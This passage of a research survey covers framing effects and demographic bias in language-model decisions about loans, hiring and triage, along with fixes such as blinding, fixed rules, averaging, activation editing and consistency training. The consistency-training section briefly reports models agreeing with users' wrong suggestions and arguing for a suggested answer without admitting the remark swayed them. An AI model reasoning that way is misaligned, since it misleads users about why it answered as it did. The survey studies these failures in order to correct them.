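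Credentials may matter more in real cases than in invented ones. Basu and Chakraborty made 300 pairs from the records of real defendants in the data behind ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. GPT-5.2 gave different decisions in 7 of 50 pairs (14%) when the source of a risk assessment changed, and in 8 of 50 (16%) when the description emphasized rehabilitation instead of reoffending. In the invented criminal cases, the average rates across all 11 models were 2.8% and 1.8%. Fifty pairs is a small sample, and the comparison is between one model and an average of 11. The second result is also weak evidence about phrasing, because rehabilitation and reoffending are different facts.

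### Why one benchmark gives 32% and the other 5%

The difference between the two benchmarks remains when the same model is tested on both. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its decision in response to gain-loss wording in 32.6% of Zhang and colleagues' pairs, and in response to phrasing in 8% of Basu and Chakraborty's. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 23.4% and 7%.

The difference in answer options probably matters most. Zhang and colleagues allowed "uncertain", which was involved in 98% of the changes, while Basu and Chakraborty made the models commit to a decision. A model that leans slightly against an investment under one wording and strongly against it under the other would switch between "uncertain" and "no" in the first benchmark, but would refuse both times in a forced choice. Counting only direct reversals would give FrameBench-HPS a lower rate, 0.63%. That comparison would also be unfair,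 because some "uncertain" answers would become reversals if the model had to choose.

The prompts also differ in how much information they contain. FrameBench-HPS gives the model almost no facts besides a probability, which is always between 20% and 80%, where the right advice is often unclear. ICE-Guard's descriptions include qualifications, finances or evidence, and the reworded fact is one of several.

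Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, examined whether extra information reduces the effect of gain-loss wording. Each case put 600 people, 600 machines, 600 hectares or a $600,000 fund at risk. The models chose between a safe option that would save a third and a gamble that would save all or nothing. Each choice appeared in two versions, one describing what would be saved and the other what would be lost. Before choosing, a model could read up to four of seven cards about topics such as cost, timing and the worst case.

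The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option under the gain wording.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |

Two cards narrowed the gap in every model, which supports the idea that sparse prompts exaggerate the effect. But most cards counted against the gamble, so they could have pushed the models toward the safe option without making them less sensitive to wording. The prompt format also changed when cards became available. GPT-4o-mini's gap was larger with four cards than with none, so a lender can't assume that a fuller file will solve the problem.

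The results also depend on the exact sentences used. When Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased the scenarios but kept the gain or loss wording, the gap without cards varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model, so a flip rate from one set of sentences is a rough guide at best. Running FrameBench-HPS again with a forced choice, and then with full case files, would show how much each difference contributes.

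### Questions that suggest an answer

A user can also influence a model by naming an answer in the question. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Framing QA* with 756 cases from law, finance, medicine and robotics. In one legal case, which lawyers had classed as a question about courts, somebody wants to bring a small-claims action against a national chain whose local branch has closed. Some versions asked the model whether it was a courts question, and others whether it was a consumer question. Further versions added a "not" or a reason for the suggested answer.

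Nine open models with up to 70 billion parameters answered the text questions. On multiple-choice questions with neutral wording, they were right 55 to 62% of the time. Accuracy was 70 to 90% when the right answer was named in the question and 48 to 62% when a wrong one was. A user with a correct hunch would usually have it confirmed, but a user with a wrong hunch would get slightly worse help than someone with no opinion.

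Kim and colleagues also counted how often a model answered every version of a case correctly. The models did so for 1.4 to 35.2% of cases on multiple choice and for none on yes-or-no questions. The zero is partly due to the number of yes-or-no versions, about 63 per case. A model that got each one right 99% of the time, independently, would get all 63 right in only 53% of cases. But the models' average accuracy on these questions was 52 to 61%, so they were often wrong whatever the wording.

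On the multiple-choice test, the best model, Phi-4, answered more than a third of the cases correctly in all of their roughly 33 versions. If its errors had been randomly distributed, it would have done this for almost no cases. Its errors were concentrated in particular cases, as changed decisions are in audits of hiring and medicine.

Adding "not" to a question reverses the correct answer, so a consistent model should answer the two versions differently. Such pairs also test whether the model can handle negation, which is a separate skill. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) has a tidier design for medical questions. It inserts treatments and conditions from 368 reviews of medical evidence into matched positive and negative templates with similar grammar.

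### "Approve" or "reject"

The wording of the question can also change the result of a fairness test. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) started with yes-or-no decisions from an existing benchmark, such as whether an insurer should approve a flood claim. They added versions that asked whether the insurer should reject the claim, which made "no" the favorable answer.

For each wording, groups were compared on the log odds of a favorable decision, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of that decision. Gemma-3-12B favored non-binary people over men by 0.22 when the question was positive, but favored men by 0.25 when it was negative. If a man had a 50% chance of a favorable decision under the negative wording, a non-binary person would have about a 44% chance. Qwen2.5-7B favored women over men by 0.09 under the positive wording, but favored men by 0.69 under the negative one. If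 a man had a 50% chance under both wordings, a woman's chance would be about 52% under the positive wording and 33% under the negative one.

An auditor who asked Qwen only about approvals would have seen a small advantage for women. The name audits in hiring and lending mostly used one form of question, so some of the gaps they found might shrink, grow or reverse with the other form. Lim and colleagues' main results come from eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the decisions come from a single run. Larger models should be tested before anyone assumes that they behave the same way.

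Neither positive nor negative questions are reliably safer. When a story didn't say which of two people had behaved in a certain way, the models relied on stereotypes about twice as much if the question was negative, such as who had acted irrationally. But in a test with open-ended questions, the models gave harmful answers more often when asked why men are so logical than when asked why women are so emotional, perhaps because a compliment is harder to recognize as a stereotype.

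### A vote described in two ways

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports the widest shift in a large test. Wang and Zhang asked 82 models how they would vote in an imaginary choice between A and B. Voters who choose A survive, and those who choose B die if fewer than half of the voters choose B. When the prompt described the choice this way, the models chose B in 4.3% of runs. They chose B in 68.8% of runs when a second prompt explained that the B voters would die if most people chose A, and that everyone would survive if most chose B.

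The two prompts have the same rules except in an exact tie. But the first states that A is safe, while the second leaves the reader to work that out. The second also draws attention to the outcome in which everyone lives, which could change how a model expects others to vote. Some of the shift may therefore be a reasonable response to the different emphasis. Under the second prompt, models chose B in 25.4% of the runs where they reasoned first and in 81.1% of the other runs. Many of the answers given without reasoning first may have come from models that hadn't inferred that A was safe.

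### Models and people on the same choices

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between gambles. Models trained for mathematical reasoning, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose almost the same way whether the outcomes were gains or losses. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, were considerably more sensitive to the wording than people were.

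This seems to conflict with FrameBench-HPS, where Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about a third of its recommendations, but the difference may come from the tasks. A model can calculate which of two gambles pays more on average, but not whether someone should quit a part-time job to study for an exam. A loan decision can be of either kind. If the lender has a fixed cutoff for default risk, the model only has to compare two numbers. The wording could affect its answer more when it is only asked whether the loan seems wise.

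Chandramouli and Gernand also gave their four original scenarios to 198 students. When students opened at most one card before deciding, they chose the safe option 19 percentage points more often under the gain wording than under the loss wording. The models' gaps without cards were 27 to 79 points, but these figures aren't directly comparable with the students' gap. Each student saw the outbreak and fund scenarios only as gains, then the storm and wildfire scenarios only as losses, so the topic and order may have affected the result. Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem produced a 50-point gap among students, which is within the models' range.

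Loss wording made models gamble more in Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios, but in FrameBench-HPS it made them advise against taking a chance. People show both patterns. A gamble offers them a way to avoid a certain loss, but an action looks worse when it is the only option with a stated chance of failure. The closest human parallel to FrameBench-HPS is the lung cancer study, in which people were less willing to choose surgery when the outcomes were given as death rates. A tester therefore can't assume that loss wording makes a model cautious, and should check which option the wording makes look worse.

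## Reducing changed decisions without retraining the model

A lender that finds too many changed decisions can try to reduce them without replacing or retraining its model. It can change the prompt, change the file before the model reads it, take the final decision away from the model, or alter the model's internal calculations. Some of these fixes still depend on the model to ignore a name or a turn of phrase, while others keep such differences out of the model's input.

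### Telling the model not to discriminate

The easiest fix is to add a sentence or two to the prompt, then rerun the matched pairs to test it. Early results were encouraging. Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had Anthropic's Claude 2.0 make yes-or-no decisions in invented cases, such as job and credit applications, and found that it sometimes discriminated for or against some groups. According to Karvonen and Marks, who adapted the same cases, a plain request not to let race, gender or age influence the decision largely solved the problem.

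That success didn't carry over to the longer hiring prompts Karvonen and Marks tested. Interview rates differed by about 15 percentage points in the worst combination of model, company text and instruction.

Lim and colleagues tested several published prompts meant to reduce bias on their approve-or-reject questions, which they had built from Tamkin and colleagues' cases. Some prompts told the model to treat all groups equally, and others told it to act as an unbiased person or to explain its reasoning before answering. On these questions, the prompts sometimes narrowed the gaps between groups and sometimes widened them.

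An instruction can also change the overall hiring rate, not only the gap between men and women. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that neither asking for reasons nor adding a statement in favor of diversity reliably reduced gender bias in hiring. Asking for reasons also made the models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone. Suppose a model hires 50% of men and 46% of women, and a new prompt cuts both rates by 40%, to 30% and 27.6%. The gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 2.4, but a woman's chance of being hired is still 8% lower than a man's.

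In the mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues, some instructions even widened the gaps. The researchers suggest that such instructions may draw a model's attention to the neighborhood without stopping the model from using it.

Instructions are still worth trying because they take little effort. The lender can compare several wordings of the instruction on one set of pairs, then check the best one on a fresh set, since the best of ten will have scored well partly by luck. Any later change to the prompt requires another test.

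### Removing names and other cues

Blinding means removing identity cues from a file before the model reads it. Software replaces every applicant's name with the same placeholder, changes "he" and "she" to "they", deletes titles and photographs, and stores the originals so that staff can match each decision to the right person. Versions that differed only in those details become identical, so any remaining flips are noise. In Young and Matthews's triage audit, deleting name, age and gender removed nearly all of Gemini-3-Flash's flips.

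For the same reason, a test that swaps only names can't show whether blinding protects real applicants. Every model will pass it, apart from noise, but real applicants differ in more than their names. The hiring audits found that colleges and writing style can still reveal race or gender.

Software could remove these cues too, but some of them carry useful information. An employer might shorten "BS in computer science, Howard University" to "BS in computer science", and "treasurer, National Society of Black Engineers" to "treasurer, professional society". It could then no longer use the college's name to judge the quality of the degree. Rewriting the whole resume in a neutral style would hide more cues. If a language model does the rewriting, software should delete the names first, because Nghiem and colleagues found that a name can change the summary a model writes.

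To find out how much is left, the employer can have a second program guess each applicant's group from the blinded files. If half the applicants are women and the program guesses correctly only half the time, it has found no usable cues to gender. If it guesses correctly 80% of the time, cues remain, but the hiring model may not use them. To test whether it does, the employer can compare the model's decisions on matched pairs of files that differ in the remaining cues, such as the college.

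Blinding is the wrong fix when the decision should depend on the deleted detail. Triage for lower abdominal pain, for example, depends on the patient's sex. A lender or employer that blinds its model should still keep the deleted details on record, because it needs them to compare approval rates between groups.

### Putting files into a standard form

The lender can convert every version of a case to one standard form. Deleting the wording that varies would also remove the default rate, which the model needs. If c is the conversion, and c(x) = c(T(x)) for a case x and its reworded version T(x), then the model receives identical text for both, so f(c(x)) = f(c(T(x))) for any model f.

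Zhang and colleagues tested this on gain-loss framing. They replaced each probability with a sentence giving the chance of each outcome, so "a 60% chance of success" and "a 40% chance of not succeeding" both became a 60% probability of a positive outcome and a 40% probability of no positive outcome. They used the same three models and 32 conversational scenarios as in their noise measurement.

| Prompt | Recommendation changed | Rise in risk score under loss wording |
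|---|---|---|
| Gain or loss wording alone | 34.2% | 0.36 |
| Instruction to consider both probabilities | 22.8% | 0.15 |
| Both probabilities stated | 6.7% | −0.01 |

The instruction to work out the missing probability and ignore whether the outcome sounded positive or negative removed only a third of the changes. Stating both probabilities brought the rate down to about the level of noise, measured by how often repeated runs of one unconverted prompt disagreed (7.1%). We should expect this if the gain and loss prompts had become the same text. The models were no less sensitive to wording than before.

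Decisions could still depend on the wording of the standard form. Zhang and colleagues always put the positive outcome first. If that order makes a model more willing to recommend an action, it will do so for every user, and comparing matched pairs won't reveal the effect because both versions contain the same sentence. The lender can check by running its files with the order reversed. If approvals rise or fall, the lender has to choose an order on other grounds, such as which one better predicts repayment.

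Conversion is easy when the probability comes from a database, because software can write both numbers, but it is harder in free text. A 30% chance of full recovery means a 70% chance of anything less, which a careless rewrite might turn into a 70% chance of death. Software can check that the numbers add up to 100, but a person or a second model has to check that each number is attached to the right outcome. Conversion also removes any hint the writer gave through their choice of words, so a hospital should keep the nurse's original note where the doctor can see it.

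Software can also remove extra spaces and extra exclamation marks, two of the edits that changed medical advice in Gourabathina and colleagues' test. A spell-checker is riskier, because it might replace one drug's name with another's.

When no simple program can do the conversion, the model can consider the other wording itself. In Lim and colleagues' method, DeFrame, the model takes four calls to answer the question, restate it with the opposite wording, write a short guideline for answering both versions fairly, and revise its first answer. On questions about stereotypes, DeFrame cut the difference in bias between positive and negative wordings by an average of 92% across eight small models.

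DeFrame reduced the difference between wordings for Llama-3.1-8B from 12.3 points to 0.2 on questions about disability, but only from 3.9 to 2.5 on questions about gender. Revising the answer without the other steps increased the difference on gender questions to 5.1 points. Unlike conversion by software, DeFrame doesn't guarantee the same decision for each version, because the model still sees different text.

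### Letting a fixed rule decide

A more drastic change is to have the model report the facts and leave the decision to ordinary software. In Basu and Chakraborty's lending example, the model reads the application and fills in a short form that records credit (good, fair or poor), employment (stable or unstable), debt relative to income (low, medium or high) and the purpose of the loan. A program then awards two points for good credit, one for stable employment and one for low debt, and approves any application with at least two points. The form has no field for a name or an analyst's reputation.

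They tried this on nine of the models in their benchmark, with a separate form and rule for each of the ten fields. The table shows the share of pairs in which the decision changed.

| Model | Model decides | Fixed rule decides |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3% | 2.7% |
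| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 6.2% |

The median reduction was 49%. GPT-5.2 got worse, which Basu and Chakraborty attribute to inconsistent form-filling. That result is borderline, since the 3.7% is only 11 flips in 300 pairs. For most models, the second column also comes from larger sets of cases, so the cases may explain part of any difference.

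The averages combine very different results across fields. In hiring, changing a credential flipped 10.9% of decisions when the models decided and none when the rule did. In finance, the rule roughly halved the flips from credentials and phrasing, to about 10% each. In education, the rule increased flips in admission decisions from 0.9% to 12.2% for credentials and from zero to 16.3% for phrasing. Basu and Chakraborty describe these flips as residual bias, but their figures suggest that the form or the rule introduced most of them.

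The lending example shows how that could happen. An applicant might have a temporary job, medium debt and a credit history on the border between good and fair. The applicant gets two points and a loan if the model writes "good", but no points and a refusal if a different name or phrase leads it to write "fair". The rule is consistent, but a slight change in one judgment can change the decision. The education form included a question about "program fit", which leaves even more to judgment.

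A better form asks for facts that software can check. In Greg Baker's file, the model would copy the annual income of $58,000 and the monthly debt payments of $900, and a program would calculate that the payments take 18.6% of his income. The program could also confirm that both numbers appear in the file. The model would enter a default rate of 8% whether the file gave that figure or the 92% repayment rate.

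Another advantage is that after a flip, the tester can compare the two completed forms, see which entry changed, and rewrite the instructions for that entry. When Basu and Chakraborty did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, its flips fell from five to four in 300 pairs, too small a change to prove that the new instructions helped.

Someone also has to write a good rule. The rule in the lending example would approve an applicant with poor credit, a stable job and low debt, and it never uses the purpose of the loan. A rule that gave points for an applicant's neighborhood would discriminate by proxy and still pass every test that swaps applicants' names.

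Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that even a good rule can't handle facts its author didn't foresee. A newly qualified doctor who starts a hospital job in two weeks might have a short credit history and no current employment. A loan officer would read the doctor's signed employment contract and probably approve the loan, but the rule would refuse it. The lender could let the model refer such files to a person, but should then also test whether referral depends on the applicant's name.

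### Averaging over every version

If the model must still make the final judgment, the lender can have it score every listed version of a file and use the average score. Let V(x) be the list of m versions made from file x, let s(v) be the model's score for version v, and let S(x) be the average of these scores over the list. Suppose x′ is another version on the same list.

1. Both files produce the same list, so V(x′) = V(x).
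2. The averages are therefore equal: S(x′) = (1/m) Σ s(v) = S(x).
3. The decision depends only on whether S reaches the cutoff, so x and x′ get the same decision.

The proof works for any scoring model, however biased. It does not cover a file y that isn't on the list, because V(y) contains different texts and their scores could be anything.

Here is an example with two names and two phrasings. The scores are invented, and the lender approves at 50 or above.

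| Version | Score | Decision on this version alone |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Baker, 92% repay | 66 | Approve |
| Greg Baker, 8% default | 54 | Approve |
| Jamal Jones, 92% repay | 56 | Approve |
| Jamal Jones, 8% default | 40 | Refuse |

The average is 216 / 4 = 54, so the lender approves the loan whichever version it receives. The lender can also use the scores to audit the model continuously. Greg Baker averages 60 and Jamal Jones 48, so the model still penalizes the second name by 12 points. Averaging splits that penalty between the two applicants, so the lender may need to move its cutoff. If moving the home to another neighborhood lowered all four scores by 10 points, the average would be 44 and the lender would refuse the loan. The lender would need to average more versions to protect against that change.

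Software can easily violate the first line of the proof by keeping the applicant's own name and adding three others. Greg Baker's list then differs from Jamal Jones's, so their averages can differ too. The software has to replace every applicant's name with the same fixed set of names. The average is then the same for any original name, even one outside the set, as long as no trace of that name remains in an email address or a signature.

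The second line requires each version to get the same score every time it is run. At temperature 1, an average of four yes-or-no answers would still vary by chance. The lender can instead calculate scores from the model's word probabilities, though these may still differ slightly between runs on a hosted model.

The cost rises in proportion to the number of versions of each application. At one cent per call, processing 10,000 applications a month costs $100 with one version of each and $400 with four. Ten names, two phrasings and two document orders make 40 versions, which raises the monthly cost to $4,000. Converting probabilities to a standard form first would halve that, because the software would need only one phrasing.

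Averaging only borderline files requires fewer model runs, but it lets wording change some decisions again. Suppose four versions of the same file score 62, 48, 46 and 36, for an average of 48, and the lender averages only when the first score it receives falls between 40 and 60. If the applicant submits the version that scores 62, the lender approves it immediately. If the applicant submits the version that scores 48, the lender averages all four scores and refuses the application.

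The list should contain only edits that a panel has labeled invariant. For example, averaging a triage model's ratings over "man" and "woman" would make a woman with abdominal pain look less urgent than she is and a man with the same symptoms look more urgent than he is.

### Editing the model's activations

The most invasive fix, activation editing, changes the model's internal calculations rather than the prompt or the file. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. Some combination of these numbers tends to differ between files with White-sounding names and files with Black-sounding names, and activation editing is meant to make that combination the same for everyone.

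Karvonen and Marks do this in four steps at each layer, once for race and once for gender.

First, they run the model on texts that differ in the attribute and compute the average activations for each group, r₊ and r₋.

Second, they subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation σ, and scale the result to length 1:

d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + 0.0001), u = d / ‖d‖

The division, called whitening, keeps numbers that vary widely in every text from dominating the result. That result, u, is the direction in which the groups differ.

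Third, they find the midpoint between the groups along that direction, where ⟨r, u⟩ measures how far r extends along u:

b = ½(⟨r₊, u⟩ + ⟨r₋, u⟩)

Fourth, while the model reads a real file, they move every activation v to the midpoint:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, with group averages of (9, 1) and (5, 1) and standard deviations of 2 and 1. The groups differ only in the first number, so u = (1, 0) and b = 7. Activations of (8, 3) for Greg Baker's file and (5.5, 3) for Jamal Jones's would both become (7, 3). The second number, which might represent income, stays the same. To correct for race and gender together, the model subtracts both corrections. The activations then land exactly on both midpoints only if the two directions are perpendicular, because otherwise moving them along one direction also shifts them along the other.

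Karvonen and Marks derived their directions from Tamkin and colleagues' invented cases and applied them to real resumes in four open models. Gaps in interview rates that had reached 11 percentage points usually fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5. The method's main advantage over blinding is that it also worked when only a college suggested the candidate's race. Karvonen and Marks report that an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025) removed only about half the bias and transferred poorly between prompt formats.

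Karvonen and Marks also tested the edited models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, to see what else the edit damaged. Scores fell by 0.10 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.48 for Gemma-2 27B and 1.11 for Gemma-3 27B. Gemma-3 12B lost the most, falling 3.71 points from 73.19% to 69.48%. In settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by no more than 1.8%. A cruder edit, which removed the component along u instead of moving it to the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. In the two-number example, the cruder edit would change 8 and 5.5 to 0, far from the usual range for either group.

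These are the strongest results for any fix to racial and gender gaps in realistic hiring prompts, but they have limits. Karvonen and Marks measured gaps between groups, so decisions that flipped in opposite directions could have canceled out. MMLU doesn't test whether an edited model still picks the better candidate. The edit covered only two racial groups and two genders. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which the companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini don't give their customers.

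Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage experiment suggests that an edit could work well for one group and poorly for the other, which is a reason to check each group separately. Gemma-3's decisions showed no racial gap, yet the difference between its activations for Black and White names grew through nearly all of its layers. Adding this difference to activations in sensitive middle layers reversed almost all the decisions in some tests. Shifting the activations for White-named files toward the Black average had a much larger effect than the opposite shift, and the reverse was true for Qwen2.5. These shifts were 5 to 40 times the average difference between the groups, so an ordinary name wouldn't have such an effect.

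Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, propose a more general procedure. They create pairs of records that differ in race, switch off each layer in turn to see which contributes most to the difference in predictions, and then add a correction to that layer:

a′ = a + αv

Here, a is the layer's activations, v is the difference between the activations for the original and altered records, and α sets the strength. The procedure resembles Karvonen and Marks's but adds a chosen amount of v instead of moving each file's activations to a midpoint.

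Anderson and colleagues tested it on TabPFN, a model that uses the same basic architecture as a language model but reads tables of data. They used two datasets, one on urinary infections in children and one on reoffending. In half the tests, they changed only the recorded race. In the rest, a small language model also changed any other details it predicted race would have affected. This second approach comes closer to Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness, but it depends on the language model's predictions about the effects of race.

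The correction reduced the effect of race on predicted probabilities in seven of eight combinations of correction and dataset, by between 1.8 and 15.4 percentage points. The largest reduction also lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. In the eighth combination, the effect of race grew by 16.5 points at the strength used throughout, although weaker corrections had reduced it, so a user who picked a strength without testing it could make the model less fair.

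Some of the successes may have little effect on decisions. In two of the tests on the infection data, the correction changed the probabilities but none of the predicted labels. The layer that contributed most accounted for only 1.6% of the effect of race, so it is unclear why correcting it helped so much. The framework needs to be tested on a language model before a lender could rely on it.

### Choosing a fix

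The lender should choose its first fix based on the fault it found. It should hide names from the model if swapping them changes decisions, and put applications into a standard form if rephrasing them does. Both fixes cost little and fully remove the differences they cover. If colleges or writing style still cause a gap, the lender can average the model's outputs over several versions of each application, or edit the model's activations if it runs an open model on its own computers. Each fix produces a new system, so the lender has to rerun all its matched pairs, including those where the decision should change.

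| Fix | Fault it treats | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to discriminate | Group gaps, in some models and prompts | The prompt |
| Blinding | Flips caused by names, pronouns and other cues that software can delete | The file, before the model reads it |
| Standard form | Flips caused by gain-loss phrasing, spacing and punctuation | The file, and software to convert it |
| Restating the question and revising the answer | Different bias under positive and negative questions | The prompt, and four calls per question |
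| Extraction with a fixed rule | Credentials and phrasing that sway an overall judgment | The prompt, a written rule and control of the final decision |
| Averaging over versions | Flips among versions that the lender can list in advance | Numerical scores, and one call per version |
| Activation editing | Race and gender gaps caused by cues too indirect to delete | The model's internal numbers while it runs |

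## Training a model to give the same answer

A developer can also train the model further on matched pairs until it gives both versions the same answer, which researchers call consistency training. Unlike blinding, averaging and activation editing, this changes the trained model itself, so the lender needs no extra software or extra calls for each application. However, the lender must have a model it can retrain or use a company that offers fine-tuning, which means further training on a customer's own examples.

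### Swapped copies and penalties

The simplest approach is to add an edited copy of each training example with the same correct answer. A lender with records of past loans could copy Greg Baker's file, change the name to Jamal Jones, and label both files "repaid". Garg and colleagues tried this with their program for spotting abusive comments, swapping words such as "gay" and "straight". On harmless comments, the average difference in predicted toxicity between a comment and its swapped copies fell only slightly, from 0.140 to 0.127. On harmless sentences built from templates, the difference rose from 0.180 to 0.226.

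Training on swapped copies never compares the two predictions with each other. Garg and colleagues therefore added a penalty that does:

loss = Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

J measures how far the prediction f(x) is from the correct label y, as in ordinary training. The program converts the score g(x) into a probability, x′ is a swapped copy of x chosen at random, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The program gives "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% probability, which correspond to scores of about 3.9 and −3.9. With λ at 1, the difference between the scores adds about 7.8 to the loss, and the program can reduce this penalty only by bringing the scores closer together.

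With λ at 5, the average difference on harmless comments fell to 0.002, and both sentences scored 14%. The program separated toxic from harmless comments about as well as before. But the difference fell only from 0.091 to 0.076 for identity words not used in training.

The trained program also missed comments in which the identity word was the insult, as in "That's so gay". Of the 83 toxic comments that it missed and the original program caught, 27 were ones whose toxicity depended on which group they named. Garg and colleagues tried to avoid this by applying the penalty only to harmless comments. The differences among toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the program learned to represent all the identity words in almost the same way. So a lender that trains only on pairs labeled invariant can't assume that the model will still give different answers to the two cases in a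 dependent pair.

Swapped copies are hard to write when the irrelevant feature is something like tone. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) found that, without copies, what a penalty should require depends on whether the text influences the answer being predicted or the answer influences the text. When shoppers vote on whether a product review is helpful, the text influences their votes. In the basic case, the penalty should then make predictions independent of the review's tone, which is the irrelevant feature. When a program predicts a film's star rating from a review, the reviewer's opinion came first and shaped the text. If the irrelevant feature is the film's genre, the penalty should make predictions independent of genre among reviews with the same rating.

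If the irrelevant feature is race, the penalty for the shoppers' votes amounts to demographic parity. The penalty for the film ratings amounts to equalized odds, under which people with the same true outcome get the same spread of predictions whatever their group. The wrong penalty may fail to make the program invariant or throw away useful information. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) shows that even with the right penalty, a program can meet these statistical conditions and still change its predictions by any amount when the irrelevant feature changes, so a lender that can write copies of a case with that feature swapped should use them.

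### Copying the answer to a clean prompt

Garg and colleagues needed a correct label for every comment, but later methods use the model's own answers instead. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) tests a way to stop remarks such as "I think the answer is B" from swaying a model, which often argues for B without mentioning the remark. The researchers first had the model answer each question without any remark and saved its reasoning and answer. They then added a remark favoring a randomly chosen option and fine-tuned the model to produce the saved text in reply to the altered question.

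Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions and tested it on new ones. A remark in favor of a wrong option made the model choose that option 23 percentage points more often before training and 3 points more often after. A control model trained on its own answers to questions without remarks still showed a 16-point effect, so about a third of the improvement could have come from the extra training alone.

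The training also helped with eight kinds of influence it had not included, such as a wrong example earlier in the prompt. Their average effect fell from 43 to 27 points, but the individual results varied widely. When the model judged which of two texts was better, swapping their order changed its answer 51% of the time before training and 49% after. Chua and colleagues suspect that training helped so little here because there was no inserted text for the model to ignore. This kind of training therefore probably won't fix the tendency of models to favor the candidate listed first when an employer compares two resumes in one prompt.

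Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the same idea to a model's activations:

loss = average of ‖h(altered prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

Here h stands for the activations of the model being trained, and h₀ for those of the original model, which serve as a fixed target. The average covers all layers but only the text after the inserted remark, because training on every position was unstable. This training builds the correction into the model, while activation editing has to apply it each time the model runs.

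Training on activations and training on outputs were about equally effective at making Google's Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash agree less with users' wrong suggestions. Training on saved answers from the older GPT-3.5 usually did worse, so a lender that switches to a new model should use that model to generate new target answers.

Both methods assume that one prompt is clean. When two files differ only in the applicant's name, neither Greg Baker's nor Jamal Jones's is the neutral version. The lender could save the model's decision on a file with no name and train the model to repeat it under both names. For gain-loss framing, the clean file could state both the default rate and the repayment rate. If the model makes a mistake on the clean file, the lender would then be training it to repeat that mistake on the other versions.

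### Majority votes and rewards for consistency

Another option is to train the model on its own majority answer. In *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025), the model answers each question in 4 to 15 wordings. If more than half of the answers agree, the researchers train the model to give that answer to every wording. They also train it to bring its probabilities for the wordings where it is less confident closer to those for the wordings where it is most confident. They leave out questions without a majority.

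Training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, reduced how often two wordings of the same item got different answers from about 33% to 22% across 11 language benchmarks. Average correctness rose from 47.5 to 56.5 out of 100. But in a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, correctness fell from 11.5 to 10.0 even though agreement between wordings rose from 85.0% to 87.0%. The original model was so poor at this task that its most common answer was a bad training target.

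*Flip-Flop Consistency* chooses among fixed answers. For written advice, researchers have used reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, used this method to make a one-billion-parameter model give men and women equally informative advice about jobs and investments.

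Their score depends on entropy, a measure of how varied the symbols in a text are. An answer scores higher if its entropy is high and close to that of the answer for the other gender. But a list of nursing jobs can have the same entropy as a list of engineering jobs, and a sensible answer can have the same entropy as the same symbols shuffled into nonsense.

For job questions, the average entropy was 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women before training, and 4.56 for both afterwards. The difference before training was not statistically significant for either job or investment questions. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that men and women get the same recommendations after training.

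### Why ordinary reinforcement learning widened the gaps

Developers already use reinforcement learning to make models helpful, but it can also make them less consistent. Demir and colleagues showed this in Qwen3-4B, another small model from Alibaba. They first fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts that mentioned no people. The fine-tuned model treated groups much alike but wasn't very helpful. They then ran 1,000 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning on matched prompts that differed only in race (Black or White) or gender (female or male).

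The scores came from a reward model, a separate model that developers train to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Training on these scores made the answers more helpful, but it also widened the gaps between groups in yes-or-no decisions and lowered accuracy on questions that required equal treatment.

The reward model was part of the cause. Demir and colleagues used it to score answers that did not mention race or gender, each under both versions of its prompt. The same answer scored higher under the White version in 69% of comparisons and under the male version in 74%. The table shows the average advantage.

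| Versions compared | Answers the model wrote for the White or male version | Answers the model wrote for the Black or female version |
|---|---|---|
| White minus Black | 0.331 | 0.153 |
| Male minus female | 0.379 | 0.088 |

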